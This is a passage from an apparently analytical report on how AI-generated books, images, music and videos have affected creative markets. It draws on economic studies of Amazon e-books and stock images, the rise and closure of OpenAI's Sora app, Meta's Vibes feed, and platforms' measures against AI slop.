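Losing 7% or 8% of likes would hardly discourage a producer of low-effort videos. If a label cuts each video's engagement by 7%, posting 7.5% more videos makes up the loss. Luck matters far more than the label, since a TikTok account's most popular video typically gets dozens of times as many views as its median one. A creator who spends a week on each video and uses AI for one scene can't make up the loss as easily, so the label could harm careful work more than slop.

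Most of these experiments also showed people only one work or a few, while the Reddit users were complaining about seeing the same cat repeatedly. Someone could rate the first cat video highly and still be sick of them by the fortieth.

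## 2022–2026: What buyers did with AI-made books, images and music

Amazon requires authors to tell it when AI has written a book, but not when AI has only helped, and it doesn't share these disclosures with shoppers. Its e-book shop therefore resembles a large blind comparison in which people spend their own money and can choose any book on sale.

Joel Waldfogel had estimated with Luis Aguiar what listeners gained from the extra music of the 2000s. He and Imke Reimers have since asked the same question about e-books. In the latest version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), they report that monthly releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025. The average new book had fewer readers than before, but the number of modestly used books rose.

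### Three times as many e-books

The May 2026 version of the economics paper *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* counts new English-language e-books by searching Amazon month by month in 30 categories. The total stayed at about 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025, releases grew ninefold in travel and fivefold in self-help, but only by about 30% in literature and fiction.

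Older ways of counting books had not shown the increase. American copyright registrations hardly changed between 2020 and 2024, and the number of new books with an ISBN, the publishing trade's standard identifier, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. Many people who self-publish on Amazon neither register their copyright nor get an ISBN.

The economists used Pangram's detector to check about the first 1,000 words of 48,193 randomly chosen titles for AI text. It flagged almost none of the books released before 2023. The share flagged then rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and over 60% during 2025. The 2025 share fits the number of releases. If people kept writing 100,000 books a month without AI, the other 200,000 of the 300,000 released each month in late 2025, or 67%, would be AI books.

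In the eight narrow categories for which Reimers and Waldfogel had complete lists, the tenth most prolific author published about 20 books a year between 2015 and 2022, and more than 100 in 2025. One newcomer had 456 titles with a total of 37 ratings.

### How much people read them

Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so the economists used each book's number of ratings instead. In an older set of sales estimates, the correlation between ratings and sales was about 0.6 from seven months after publication. Older books have had longer to collect ratings, so the economists measured how fast ratings grew between 6 February and 5 April 2026 for books of different ages, and projected each book's total to six years after its release. For a book published in December 2025, nearly all of the total is a forecast.

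The May version calls this measure "quality", meaning whatever leads people to buy a book. "Usage", the word in the latest title, is more accurate, because a dull thriller may have far more readers than a fine monograph.

Reimers and Waldfogel found that, on average, a book with AI text got 61% fewer ratings than a human-written one from the same category and month. Its average star rating was also about 0.2 stars lower. AI books were cheaper, at an average of $7.93 compared with $16.53, though the human-written books included many older ones and were more often in expensive categories.

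In categories where releases grew faster, the 200 most-rated new books of the month did no better than those in other categories. Beyond about 600th place, a doubling of releases was associated with roughly 2.3 times as many ratings for the book at a given rank. In the January 2026 version, the improvement began just outside the top 100. AI had raised the quality of the 700th-best new book of the month but not the 50th-best.

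These books have readers, but not many. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated in January that the 100th-ranked book in a category sells an average of 2,291 copies in its first five years, and the 1,000th-ranked book sells 397. The medians were 686 and 57. These figures include some loans to subscribers.

Much of the gap between AI and human books comes from who uses AI. In the narrow categories, more than 40% of the books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by established authors. Among established authors, the less successful were more likely to use AI. In 2023 the expected number of ratings for an AI book was 89% lower than for a human book by any author, but only 35% lower than for a human book by the same author. Even the 35% figure doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because authors may use AI only for the books they care least about.

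Both gaps narrowed over the next two years. Authors who had already published several AI books did not do significantly better with the next one, so the economists attribute the narrowing more to better models than to authors' practice.

### How much readers gained

The estimates of the benefit to readers shrank as the economists revised the paper. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from the research organisation that issued it, gives figures that fall between those of the January and May versions:

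| Source | What it compares | Gain in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| January version | Publishing as it was in 2023–2025 with publishing as it was in 2020–2022 | 21% at the actual number of releases, 53% if releases tripled |
| NBER summary | The same | About 5%, or about 10% if releases tripled |
| May version | Each year's new books with and without the AI ones | 0.44% in 2023, 3.26% in 2024, 7.23% in 2025 |
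| Latest abstract | AI books' contribution | "only modestly" |

The January abstract described the gain as "a quarter to a half", a range that assumes releases doubled or tripled. That version used no AI detector. It compared two hypothetical markets, one with only books published under the conditions before AI and one with only books published under the conditions afterwards, so it counted any other change between the two periods as an effect of AI.

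The May version's model makes it possible to work out how much people used AI books. When new books make up a small part of everything people might buy, consumer surplus is roughly proportional to

(total use)^(1 − σ)

where σ measures how similar readers find the books. The economists set it at 0.443. If AI books supply a share *a* of the total use, adding them multiplies the surplus by about 1/(1 − *a*)^0.557. A gain of 7.23% therefore means that *a* is about 12%. The same calculation gives about 6% for 2024 and under 1% for 2023. In 2025, then, more than half of new e-books contained AI text, but they accounted for only about an eighth of the use. Readers gained less than 12% because many of those who chose an AI book would have been nearly as happy with another one.

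By the same formula, the January estimate of 21% requires total use of new books to have risen by about 40% between the two periods. AI books can't have produced an increase that large if they accounted for only an eighth of use in their best year. Some of the gain that the January estimate attributes to AI must have come from readers of human-written books, from projected future ratings that were too high, or from both.

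Even the 7% depends on the assumption that removing the AI books would leave the others unchanged. It is too high if some authors who used AI would otherwise have written the same books without it, or if competition from AI books kept human authors from writing. Like the model Aguiar and Waldfogel used for music, this one leaves out the time people spend choosing.

### Twenty per cent of the novels, twelve per cent of the sales

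AI-made books can benefit readers and still reduce authors' earnings. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether authors' earnings were being diluted, as record companies had complained was happening in music. The study covered 14,419 self-published novels in popular genres such as romance, fantasy and crime, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. One of the big five publishers gave the researchers daily sales estimates up to June 2026.

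The researchers ran the full text of each novel through Pangram, whereas Reimers and Waldfogel had used only previews. They called a book substantially AI if the detector labeled more than a quarter of its text as anything other than human-written. None of the novels came with a statement about whether AI had written any part of it.

| AI text detected | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
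|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

These sales cover each book's pre-orders and first 90 days. On average, a novel with substantial AI text sold about half as many copies as one with none. That gap is smaller than the one Reimers and Waldfogel found, probably in part because Chakrabarty and colleagues left out books that never sold enough to reach Amazon's top 1.5 million. AI novels were also less common among the bestsellers, making up 10% of the top 5% by sales.

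The 12.1% figure is an average over three years in which AI novels went from rare to common. Their quarterly share of sales rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. Much of that rise reflects the growing number of AI titles, so it doesn't show that each one became more popular.

A few AI books sold extremely well. The most successful brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales in its first year, before Amazon's commission, and the highest-earning author's eight AI books brought in $1.7 million. These sums may be too high, because the sales data do not separate purchases from reading through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's $12-a-month subscription. Other authors relied on publishing many books. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times report on an author who released more than 200 romances under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly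 250 of each.

Most authors who tried AI did not publish faster afterwards. Of the 824 with enough data, 311 published more books a month after their first substantially AI novel than before it. But among the 385 who went on to publish further AI novels, 287 published faster.

The AI bestsellers were worded less originally than human ones. The researchers looked for phrases of five or more words that occur in no more than five Google Books volumes and nowhere in a very large snapshot of the web. Such phrases, for example a stomach "flip-flopping like a fish out of water", covered 45% of the text of the 50 top-earning AI novels, 37.7% of the top 50 with no AI text, and 19.1% of 200 novels that had won or been nominated for literary prizes. The measure can't show that a novel copied any particular book, but it suggests that popular genre fiction was already quite formulaic and that AI has made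 it more so.

### The fall in revenue per book

The number of novels selling at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling novel fell by more than half.

These multiples exaggerate both the growth and the fall. The researchers tracked only books released since January 2023, so the first quarter's total covers just three months of novels. If authors had released the same number every quarter, the total would still have grown 13-fold by the thirteenth quarter. Every novel in the first quarter was also new, and novels usually sell best when they are new, so revenue per novel would have fallen as the collection aged, even without AI.

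The researchers avoid this problem by comparing the pre-orders and first 90 days of novels released in 2023 with those of novels released in 2025. Revenue per selling novel fell in six of eight genres. Among novels with no AI text, it fell in seven, so the decline can't be due only to low-earning AI books pulling down the average.

The fall in revenue could still have a cause other than AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue per human-written novel rose by 35% in fantasy, supernatural and horror, where AI arrived last and spread least, and they take this as a sign that no general slump caused the losses elsewhere. But this is one group of novels out of eight, and readers may have wanted more fantasy. Average revenue also rose in 2024, when AI novels were already spreading, before falling in 2025.

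The researchers also looked at the 25 best-selling novels in each genre in their sample. Novels with no AI text held about 88% of these places in the months and genres with the fewest AI releases, and about 63% in those with the most. This drop is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because even if sales ranks were assigned at random, novels with no AI text would hold fewer places in a genre where they made up a smaller share of the titles.

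Kindle Unlimited may make dilution worse. A subscriber pays nothing extra to try an unknown author, so an AI novel needs only to look interesting enough to open. Human novels' lead over AI novels in share of sales was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles were in Kindle Unlimited. Those genres may differ in other ways too, and the researchers do not claim that the subscription caused the difference.

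### Have human authors been displaced?

Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI has not displaced authors who were publishing before it arrived, while Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that AI books are taking revenue and sales ranks from human-written ones. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mainly about how much authors write and the second about what they earn.

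Established authors have published more since 2024, and Reimers and Waldfogel report in their latest abstract that these authors' output of books without AI has been stable. Stable output doesn't rule out falling income, because an author whose novels each earn less might write more of them, or carry on for a few years before giving up. But it is evidence against the fear that human-written books would quickly disappear.

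The studies have one real disagreement. Revenue per human novel fell, but in the May version, the projected number of ratings per human-written book stayed roughly constant from 2020 to 2025. If AI books were drawing readers away from human ones, ratings per book should have fallen too. Genre fiction may have fared worse than the 30 categories as a whole, or prices may have fallen while readership held up. The projection could also be missing a recent decline, since it relies heavily on guesses about the newest books. And some of the books that study counted as human-written must have had AI text after the first 1,000 words.

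Neither study can show what human authors would have earned if nobody had used AI, because AI reached all of Amazon's shop at about the same time. Tastes, prices and the number of other novelists were also changing. A firmer answer would require comparing two similar groups of books, only one of which competed with AI.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case about training AI on copyrighted books, the judge suggested that market dilution could decide whether such training was lawful, but the authors who sued offered no evidence of it. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote their paper partly to supply that evidence. They acknowledge that readers may have gained from greater variety and lower prices, so the overall effect on welfare is unclear.

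### Stock images

Image markets have come closer to providing such a comparison. Stock-image libraries sell pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists, such as a photo of a woman filling up her car for an article about petrol prices. In December 2022 one of the largest began to accept AI images if artists labelled them, but it still banned AI from pictures featuring real brands because of copyright worries. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used the branded pictures as a comparison group. They followed 1,841 search terms covering about 3.3 million images, and measured how much more the unbranded searches changed than the branded ones.

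After the image library began accepting AI-generated images, the number of new images added each month rose by 78% and total sales rose by 39%. The number of active artists rose by 88%, although about 23% of those working without AI left. Sales of non-AI images fell substantially. The new images were more varied, and they scored about 2% higher in software that predicted from an image's appearance whether it would sell.

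Buyers could see the AI labels and filter by them, so they knew when they were choosing AI pictures. The increase in sales was larger than one would expect from the experiments in which labels lowered people's ratings. But a blogger who needs a picture of road rage isn't looking for a connection with the artist and will take any picture that fits the article.

If sales rose by 39% and images by 78%, sales per image fell by about 22%. Every picture in this library costs the same, so artists could not make up the difference by charging more. Making many more pictures was possible for someone using AI but not for a photographer who has to travel and hire models. For some of the smaller, more specialised searches, production shifted almost entirely to AI.

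Branded pictures are a good but imperfect comparison group. Some artists work in both markets, and those who lost sales to AI may have moved into branded pictures, a market which AI images could not enter. This would make the decline of human work in the unbranded searches look larger than it was. The library also checks every submission for quality and repetition, so its results may not apply to sites that accept everything.

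### Anime and manga art

In October 2022, the company behind NovelAI launched an image generator that was unusually good at the style of Japanese animation and comics. By November, AI accounted for about 22% of the illustrations posted on Pixiv, a site for drawings in that style, but only 4% of the comics, because the generator could not keep a character looking the same from one panel to the next.

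Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, compared illustrators with comic artists on Pixiv before and after the launch. Fewer than 0.5% of the artists already on the site took up AI, so they studied the rest. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists, and by 14.3% among those who linked to a page where they sold subscriptions or other work. The fall was disproportionately large among the most productive 1%.

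Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often. That matters to artists' incomes, since many give some pictures away to attract people who will pay for more. Uploads and bookmarks fell most for artists who drew characters that AI users favoured. The most exposed illustrators began to avoid the subjects and styles that AI users preferred, and to draw characters from a wider range of series.

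This is the best evidence that AI work drew attention away from human artists, as well as frightening or angering them. The losses were greatest where AI pictures were most numerous, which a general dislike of AI would not explain. The size of the loss is less certain. The true fall among illustrators was larger than 10.1% if the generator also discouraged comic artists, and smaller if viewers switched from illustrations to comics.

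Established novelists published more after AI arrived, while established illustrators published less. Nobody has tested why. One possible reason is that novelists can use AI without their readers knowing, whereas Pixiv marks AI posts. Another is that readers follow a favourite novelist from book to book, but someone scrolling through pictures of Pikachu has less reason to care who drew each one.

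### Music

HWSW reports that AI songs make up a much smaller share of plays than of uploads. If that is right, most AI songs are probably among the millions of songs that nobody plays, which take nothing from the royalty pool that musicians share.

Suppose AI songs are 40% of a streaming service's uploads and get 1% of its plays. If the service paid for every play, AI songs would take 1% of the royalty pool, and everyone else's royalties would be 1% lower than without those plays. Musicians would lose the same amount if a fraudster's software played the songs, but those plays wouldn't show whether people like AI music. A measure of AI's share of listening therefore has to exclude fake plays, while a measure of royalty dilution has to include any that the service pays for.

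### A model in which volume costs everyone

The estimate that AI books raised readers' surplus by 7% assumes that a bad book does no harm to people who don't buy it. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, make the opposite assumption. In their model, a consumer who buys a work gets a benefit of

U = θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD)

q is the work's quality, θ is how much the buyer cares about quality, and p is the price. D is the total volume of AI material on the market. The last term is the burden of searching through that material, which falls on every buyer, including those who buy only human work. β is how much the clutter bothers people, and η sets the scale. Because of the logarithm, each additional AI work adds a little less to the burden than the one before.

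Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader values a human-written novel at $10 and pays $6 for it, a benefit of $4. AI books arrive and competition brings the novel's price down to $5. If η is 1 and the volume of AI material is 9, the search cost is β × ln 10, or about 2.3β:

| How much clutter bothers the reader (β) | Search cost | Benefit after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $0.46 | $4.54 |
| 1 | $2.30 | $2.70 |
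| 2.5 | $5.76 | −$0.76, so the reader stops buying |

The reader is better off only if β is below about 0.43. Total welfare falls more easily than the reader's, because it also includes authors' profits. The $1 the reader saves on the novel is $1 its author loses, so the price cut adds nothing to the total, while the time spent searching is a loss. Cheaper AI production must therefore bring in enough new buyers, or save enough in production costs, to make up for that time. Zhang and Zhang conclude that it can't when β is above a critical value, so total welfare falls even though prices fall. They propose a tax on the volume of AI output.

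Their proof is loose in places. In it, the people who care most about quality leave the market, but by the model's own formula, those who care least about quality should be the first to stop buying a given work. This doesn't undermine the general point that making more works can leave buyers worse off if searching is hard enough.

Zhang and Zhang simulated a market with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers. They did not estimate β from any real market. The simulation can illustrate how their theory works, but the survival of some human creators is not a finding, because Zhang and Zhang chose settings under which some but not all of them would survive.

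The evidence from books and images supports parts of the model. AI cut the cost of production and greatly increased its volume, and buyers of stock images treat AI and human work as substitutes. The evidence on prices is mixed. AI e-books are cheaper than human ones, but in the January version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel found no significant change in prices in the categories where releases grew fastest. The image library's prices are fixed.

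Two other parts of the model fit the evidence poorly. The model assumes a fixed ceiling on the quality of AI work, and predicts that human work of middling quality, just above that ceiling, will disappear. No AI books were in the most heavily used group of new releases in 2023, but some were by 2025. The number of human-written books at each level of use hardly changed, so those in the middle had not disappeared.

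The most important assumption, that a large volume of content burdens everyone, remains untested. None of the market studies recorded how long people spent looking for a book or a picture. If searching had become much harder for the image library's customers, some should have given up, yet total sales rose by 39%. In Goldberg and Lam's model, poor AI images could crowd the results until buyers left. They found that the quality of the images people bought improved less in the larger markets, which may be a mild sign of congestion.

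Zhang and Zhang also count every AI work as clutter, whether or not anyone comes across it. People probably wasted little time on the 456 titles that drew 37 ratings between them. A more realistic D would count only the AI works that a search engine or feed shows to people who don't want them. A platform could then lower D without reducing uploads. Amazon has tried to limit uploads by restricting authors to three new books a day, which still allows each author over a thousand a year.

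## 2025–2026: AI video feeds and the platforms' limits on them

In September 2025, Meta and OpenAI each launched a feed made up entirely of AI-generated videos. People who opened these feeds knew that AI had made the videos, whereas Amazon shoppers usually can't tell which books AI wrote. TikTok users see AI clips whether or not they want them, but hardly anyone would open one of the new feeds without some interest in AI video.

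### Sora's six months

OpenAI introduced the Sora video generator in early 2024 and built a separate app around it in September 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Users uploaded a short video of themselves, called a "cameo", and the app put them into invented scenes. They could also let other people use their cameos. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) reports that the app had more than a million downloads in about a week and a half, while it worked only on iPhones. The app soon reached the top of Apple's US app chart.

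Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* (2026) gives monthly estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures through January. The February figure comes from *Why Sora failed* (Asplund, 2026), a report by the investment research firm Sacra. Its November figure, 3.3 million, is slightly higher than Appfigures' estimate.

| Month | Downloads worldwide |
|---|---|
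| September 2025 | 0.5 million |
| October | 2.5 million |
| November | 3.2 million |
| December | 2.2 million |
| January 2026 | 1.2 million |
| February | about 1 million |

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* (2026), the app and website stopped working on 26 April, and the API, which let other companies' software use the model, was due to shut down on 24 September.

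Downloads mostly count first-time installs, so they can fall while an app's audience grows, as long as existing users keep coming back. In Sora's case, use fell too. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the app grew to about a million users, then dropped to around 500,000 and never recovered. Kotaku's *OpenAI's video plagiarism app Sora was reportedly losing $1 million a day*, citing the same report, describes these as daily users.

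Outside estimates of Sora's use differ. Similarweb, which estimates app use from its own data, put Sora's average daily users at about 110,000 in October and 673,000 in November, according to Business Insider's *Internal documents show how many people are using Meta's Vibes AI feed*. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports a million daily users shortly after launch. If that is right, Similarweb's October figure was far too low. Asplund estimates about 5 million monthly users. At 500,000 users on a typical day, the average monthly user would have opened Sora on about three days a month, though the two figures may come from different periods.

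These figures don't count people who saw Sora's clips elsewhere. Asplund writes that people mostly watched AI videos on TikTok and Instagram, where the videos also went viral. So Sora could have been a useful tool for making clips even if few people wanted to watch them in its own feed.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

One explanation for the fall in Sora's downloads is boredom. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's Sora 2 started off scorching hot* describes a pattern common to AI products, in which interest surges out of curiosity and then falls steeply as ordinary people get bored, leaving obsessive users and trolls. The download figures fit this, but they don't show whether people tired of watching AI videos or of making them. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* describes quickly tiring of Sora's feed but finding Meta's "genuinely compelling". It cites a rule of thumb that 90% of users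 only watch, 9% edit or pass things on, and 1% create, and argues that OpenAI built Sora for the 9%. The preference for Meta's feed is one person's taste, but it suggests that someone can tire of Sora and still enjoy AI video.

Another explanation is that Sora became less fun when OpenAI restricted copyrighted characters. Early users had made videos of SpongeBob and of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, grilling Pikachu. Within days of the launch, OpenAI promised copyright owners more control, yet downloads kept rising until November. The restrictions could still have reduced demand, because OpenAI was also opening the app to Android users and to people without invitations, which would have raised downloads anyway. At the end of 2025, OpenAI signed a deal with Disney that would have brought Disney's characters to the app. Downloads still fell by 45% in January, but users may not have had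 the characters yet.

Sora was also losing roughly a million dollars a day, according to the Journal's source. With 500,000 daily users, that is $2 per user per day, or about $60 a month, while a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription included a limited number of Sora clips. Asplund estimates a much higher cost, $15 million a day. He also estimates that a ten-second clip cost about $1.30 to generate, so that amount would have paid for 11.5 million clips a day, or 23 per daily user. A million dollars would have paid for about 770,000 clips, or one and a half per user, which is easier to believe.

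Even at $1.30 a clip, OpenAI had a cost that TikTok doesn't, because it paid to generate nearly all the clips on its feed, including those that few people watched. If advertising brought in $4 per thousand views (an invented figure), each clip would need 325 views to cover that cost. Producers who post hundreds of AI clips on TikTok in the hope of one hit pay for the failures themselves, or use a free allowance from a company that pays for them.

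OpenAI said it needed Sora's computing power for other work. A spokesperson told Engadget that Sora's researchers would continue to work on simulating the world, to help with robotics (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). According to MacRumors, Altman told employees that the closure would free resources for the next generation of models. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that the company had already moved Sora's processors to a new model, code-named Spud, for coding and business products. The Decoder adds that OpenAI was under competitive pressure from Anthropic in those markets, and that staff worried low-quality videos would damage the company's reputation.

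OpenAI's change of strategy explains Sora's closure better than viewers' boredom does. OpenAI also ended the API and, according to *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026), dropped its plans for video generation inside ChatGPT. Neither depended on people scrolling through Sora's feed. Sora might have survived the processor shortage if it had been more popular, but without the shortage OpenAI could have kept it running despite its unpopularity. The closure is therefore weak evidence about what viewers wanted. The halving of Sora's daily audience is better evidence because it happened while the app was still open.

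### What became of Vibes

Meta added Vibes, a feed of AI videos, to the Meta AI app a few days before Sora's launch. Users could make short AI videos or remix other people's by changing the music or style. According to Tubefilter (2025), the app's daily users rose from 775,000 to 2.7 million in the four weeks to 17 October. The app also contains Meta's chatbot, so some of these users may not have watched any videos.

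About 2 million people a day were using Vibes by 9 November, 1% more than a week earlier, according to internal data seen by Business Insider. Molla notes in *Meta's Vibes AI video feed has 2 million daily active users* that this was more than Sora had but very little for Meta. It was equivalent to about one in 1,750 of the 3.5 billion people who used Meta's apps each day.

Meta nevertheless expanded Vibes. Meta's *Bringing Vibes to Europe* (2025) announced the European launch that November, and in February 2026 the company was testing a separate Vibes app. Meta reported that people had generated three times as much content in the Meta AI app in the last quarter of 2025 as a year earlier. Social Media Today's *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed* (2026) found this comparison misleading, because Vibes had not existed a year earlier.

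Meta was still offering Vibes in August 2026. AppGoblin's *Vibes* (2026) estimates that the separate Android app had 1.4 million installs and 136,000 monthly users. The estimate leaves out iPhone users and everyone who watched through the Meta AI app, so it doesn't show that the audience had fallen from 2 million. But Vibes remained far less popular than Meta's main apps.

### *Fruit Love Island*

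On 13 March 2026, eleven days before OpenAI announced Sora's closure, the account ai.cinema021 began posting an AI-generated serial on TikTok and YouTube. It parodied the dating show *Love Island* with human-like fruit, including Strawberina and the muscular Bananito. C21Media's *Fruit Love Island takes social media by storm* reports 22 episodes and more than 300 million views. The most popular episode had 39 million views after two weeks, according to The Star's *AI-generated Fruit Love Island takes TikTok by storm* (2026).

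The Star compares this with the 166 million people reached by the 2025 Eurovision Song Contest. The figures aren't comparable, because TikTok counts views, and one person can account for several. For a video platform, 300 million views is also a small number, since YouTube Shorts get that many in just over two minutes at the rate YouTube reported in August 2026.

Follower growth and fan activity are better signs that people liked the series. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that the account gained 3.2 million followers within about nine days, and following an account takes a deliberate choice, unlike letting a clip play. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated dating show pulls 10 million views per episode on TikTok*, viewers voted on the plot through an online form and made recaps, parodies and fan accounts, even though the characters' lips didn't match their words. The series became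 a hit even though TikTok had labelled the clips as AI-made, which may have reduced their likes, as labels did in experiments.

The creator stopped on 28 March, blaming hate and a lack of revenue, and 12 of the 22 episodes were removed from TikTok, according to Cripps in *TikTok Series 'Fruit Love Island' Reveals AI Risk After 300M Views*. Kapwing's income estimates for slop channels imply a rate of about $2 per thousand views, at which the series' 300 million views would have earned $600,000. If the creator earned nothing, such estimates can be badly wrong for a particular account, especially a new one.

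### Novelty, story and distribution

AI videos can draw a large audience without a plot, and a familiar character may be enough. Bandar Apna Dost drew two billion views with a monkey in many variations on the same scene. Other popular AI videos did tell stories. *Fruit Love Island* had characters and cliffhangers, and the minute-long melodrama about the ginger cat drew 186.5 million views. Sora had less room for stories because its subscribers could make clips of only 15 or 25 seconds.

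The comparison is also unfair to Sora because it sets one of TikTok's most successful AI productions, *Fruit Love Island*, against figures for a whole app, including its failures. The series lasted only 16 days, and Sora was also a great success 16 days after its launch. Viewers might have tired of the series too if it had continued until the summer.

Platform size alone could explain most of the difference. Asplund gives TikTok 2 billion monthly users and Sora about 5 million. A clip that 1% of users watch would get 20 million viewers on TikTok and 50,000 on Sora. TikTok's ranking also brought *Fruit Love Island* much of its audience. The episodes averaged nearly 14 million views, and even if all 3.2 million followers had watched every episode once, they would have supplied less than a quarter of those views.

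Vibes shows that owning a large platform isn't enough to draw viewers to an AI video feed. Meta could promote the feed to billions of people, but they had to open another app to watch it. TikTok users can enjoy an AI clip among human-made ones without deciding to watch AI video. The evidence suggests that people will accept AI clips in a mixed feed but rarely look for an AI-only feed. A stronger test would show the same clips to similar people in both kinds of feed.

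### Refusing payment and closing channels

While some companies built AI feeds, others tried to keep AI material out of theirs. In July 2025 YouTube renamed its rule on "repetitious" content to "inauthentic" content and explained that it covered mass-produced videos. The rule doesn't ban AI. A channel must follow it to share in advertising revenue, but one that breaks it can stay online.

A video that costs almost nothing to make can stay profitable even when it is ranked lower, the method Google's Panda update used. But it earns nothing from views if the platform won't pay for it. The rule has less effect on producers who make money by selling courses or products, or who want political influence.

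In January 2026 YouTube went further and closed 16 channels with a total of 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026). If all 16 were among the 278 slop channels that Kapwing had identified, they accounted for 16% of those channels' subscribers and 7% of their views. These are lifetime totals, so they don't show how much less slop viewers saw afterwards. That depends on what YouTube's ranking system showed them instead, which could have been other slop channels.

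YouTube has also tested a survey that asks viewers to rate AI slop on a five-point scale. A survey can reveal dislike that doesn't show up in viewing time, but viewers are poor at recognising AI. They tend to assume that pictures they like are human-made, and may do the same with video. They would then fail to flag good AI videos and wrongly flag bad human ones. These errors matter little if YouTube wants to demote poor videos however they were made, but a great deal if it uses the answers to decide who used AI.

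### Creators who never show their faces

Many people make videos without appearing in them, for example by narrating over drawings or old footage. Constantin reports complaints that YouTube's ranking now favours presenters who appear on camera, and that creators whose work is entirely human-made are losing views. The evidence comes largely from the creators, who can see that their views have fallen but not why, so it doesn't show how many of them YouTube has misjudged.

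Any check for slop will make some mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 faceless channels are slop, and a check catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag 45 innocent channels, a third of all those flagged. Asking more viewers would help if their mistakes were random, but not if most of them believed that a calm voice over stock footage must be AI.

A missing face is also a poor sign that a video is slop. Tutorials on mass production recommend faceless videos, but a generator can add a face cheaply, as the channels with synthetic newsreaders showed. A ranking that rewarded faces would encourage slop producers to add artificial ones, and a narrator too shy to appear on camera would have to fake a face or rank lower.

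### Spotify's 75 million tracks

In September 2025 Spotify said it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in the previous twelve months. That is about twice the number of new tracks Luminate counted across all streaming services in 2024, so the total must include many older tracks, or tracks that Spotify caught before Luminate could count them.

Spotify's count of spam tracks is not a count of AI songs, because it includes duplicates and artificially short tracks, which people can make without AI. The company also announced a filter that would stop recommending tracks from uploaders who used such methods. Because the filter targets conduct, Spotify can act without establishing whether a machine wrote the song. The filter should affect someone who uploads the same recording of rain under 500 titles, but not a musician who uses AI carefully on one album.

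Removing tracks that nobody plays makes little difference to listeners or musicians' royalties. The benefit of removing the 75 million tracks therefore depends on how many plays they had or would have had, which can't be determined from the total.

### Labels, switches and report buttons

By August 2026 almost every large platform was considering some restriction on AI material, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*. The measures he lists work in quite different ways:

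| Platform | Measure | What it does to the material |
|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | No longer recommends wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its public video feed | Takes away most of its likely audience, without deleting it |
| Pinterest | Lets users limit AI images in their feeds | Reduces it for people who change the setting |
| TikTok | Has expanded labels and lessons about AI | Leaves it in the feed |
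| LinkedIn | Lets users report AI slop in comments | Nothing, until LinkedIn acts on a report |
| X | Limits payment for AI deepfakes | Leaves it online but makes it less profitable |

In November 2025, TikTok also announced a control that lets users ask for less AI material. Controls like this depend on the platform identifying AI-made videos. It can use disclosures from uploaders, hidden marks that some generators add, or detection software, but each method misses some videos.

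In Kapwing's test, 59 of every 100 videos that TikTok showed a new account were AI slop. If TikTok could identify half of those videos and a user's setting removed them, about 29 would remain among 70 videos, so roughly 42% of the feed would still be slop. If TikTok could identify 90%, the share would fall to about 13%. With only half removed, a user who had asked for less AI might reasonably think the setting didn't work, which is what Reddit users said of YouTube's "not interested" button.

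Settings also don't help people who never open them. Kapwing ran its test six months after TikTok announced its control, presumably with the new account on default settings. Snapchat's rule avoids this problem because it applies to everyone, but the word "wholly" might let a producer escape it by adding a few seconds of real footage or a recorded voice.

LinkedIn's button relies on readers' judgement, which suits complaints about pointless comments better than an AI detector does, because readers can tell that a comment adds nothing whether a person or AI wrote it. But people can also report a comment because they disagree with it, or because its author used AI to correct their English. LinkedIn would have to check the reports or give more weight to users whose earlier reports were accurate.

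There is little public evidence that any of these measures has reduced the amount of slop people see. Platforms have mostly announced what they removed or changed, not how much slop users still see. YouTube removed five children's channels from its payment scheme only after the New York Times had sent them to the company, so its own checks had evidently missed some. Kapwing tested YouTube before the January closures, and repeating that test with several new accounts would give a rough idea of whether the closures reduced slop.

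### Platforms that also make the tools

The companies restricting AI video also want people to make it. Google owns both YouTube and the video generator Veo. ByteDance owns TikTok, the video generator Seedance and the editing app CapCut. Asplund argues that owning a large video platform helps these companies build better generators, because they can train the generators on the platform's videos and on records of how people responded.

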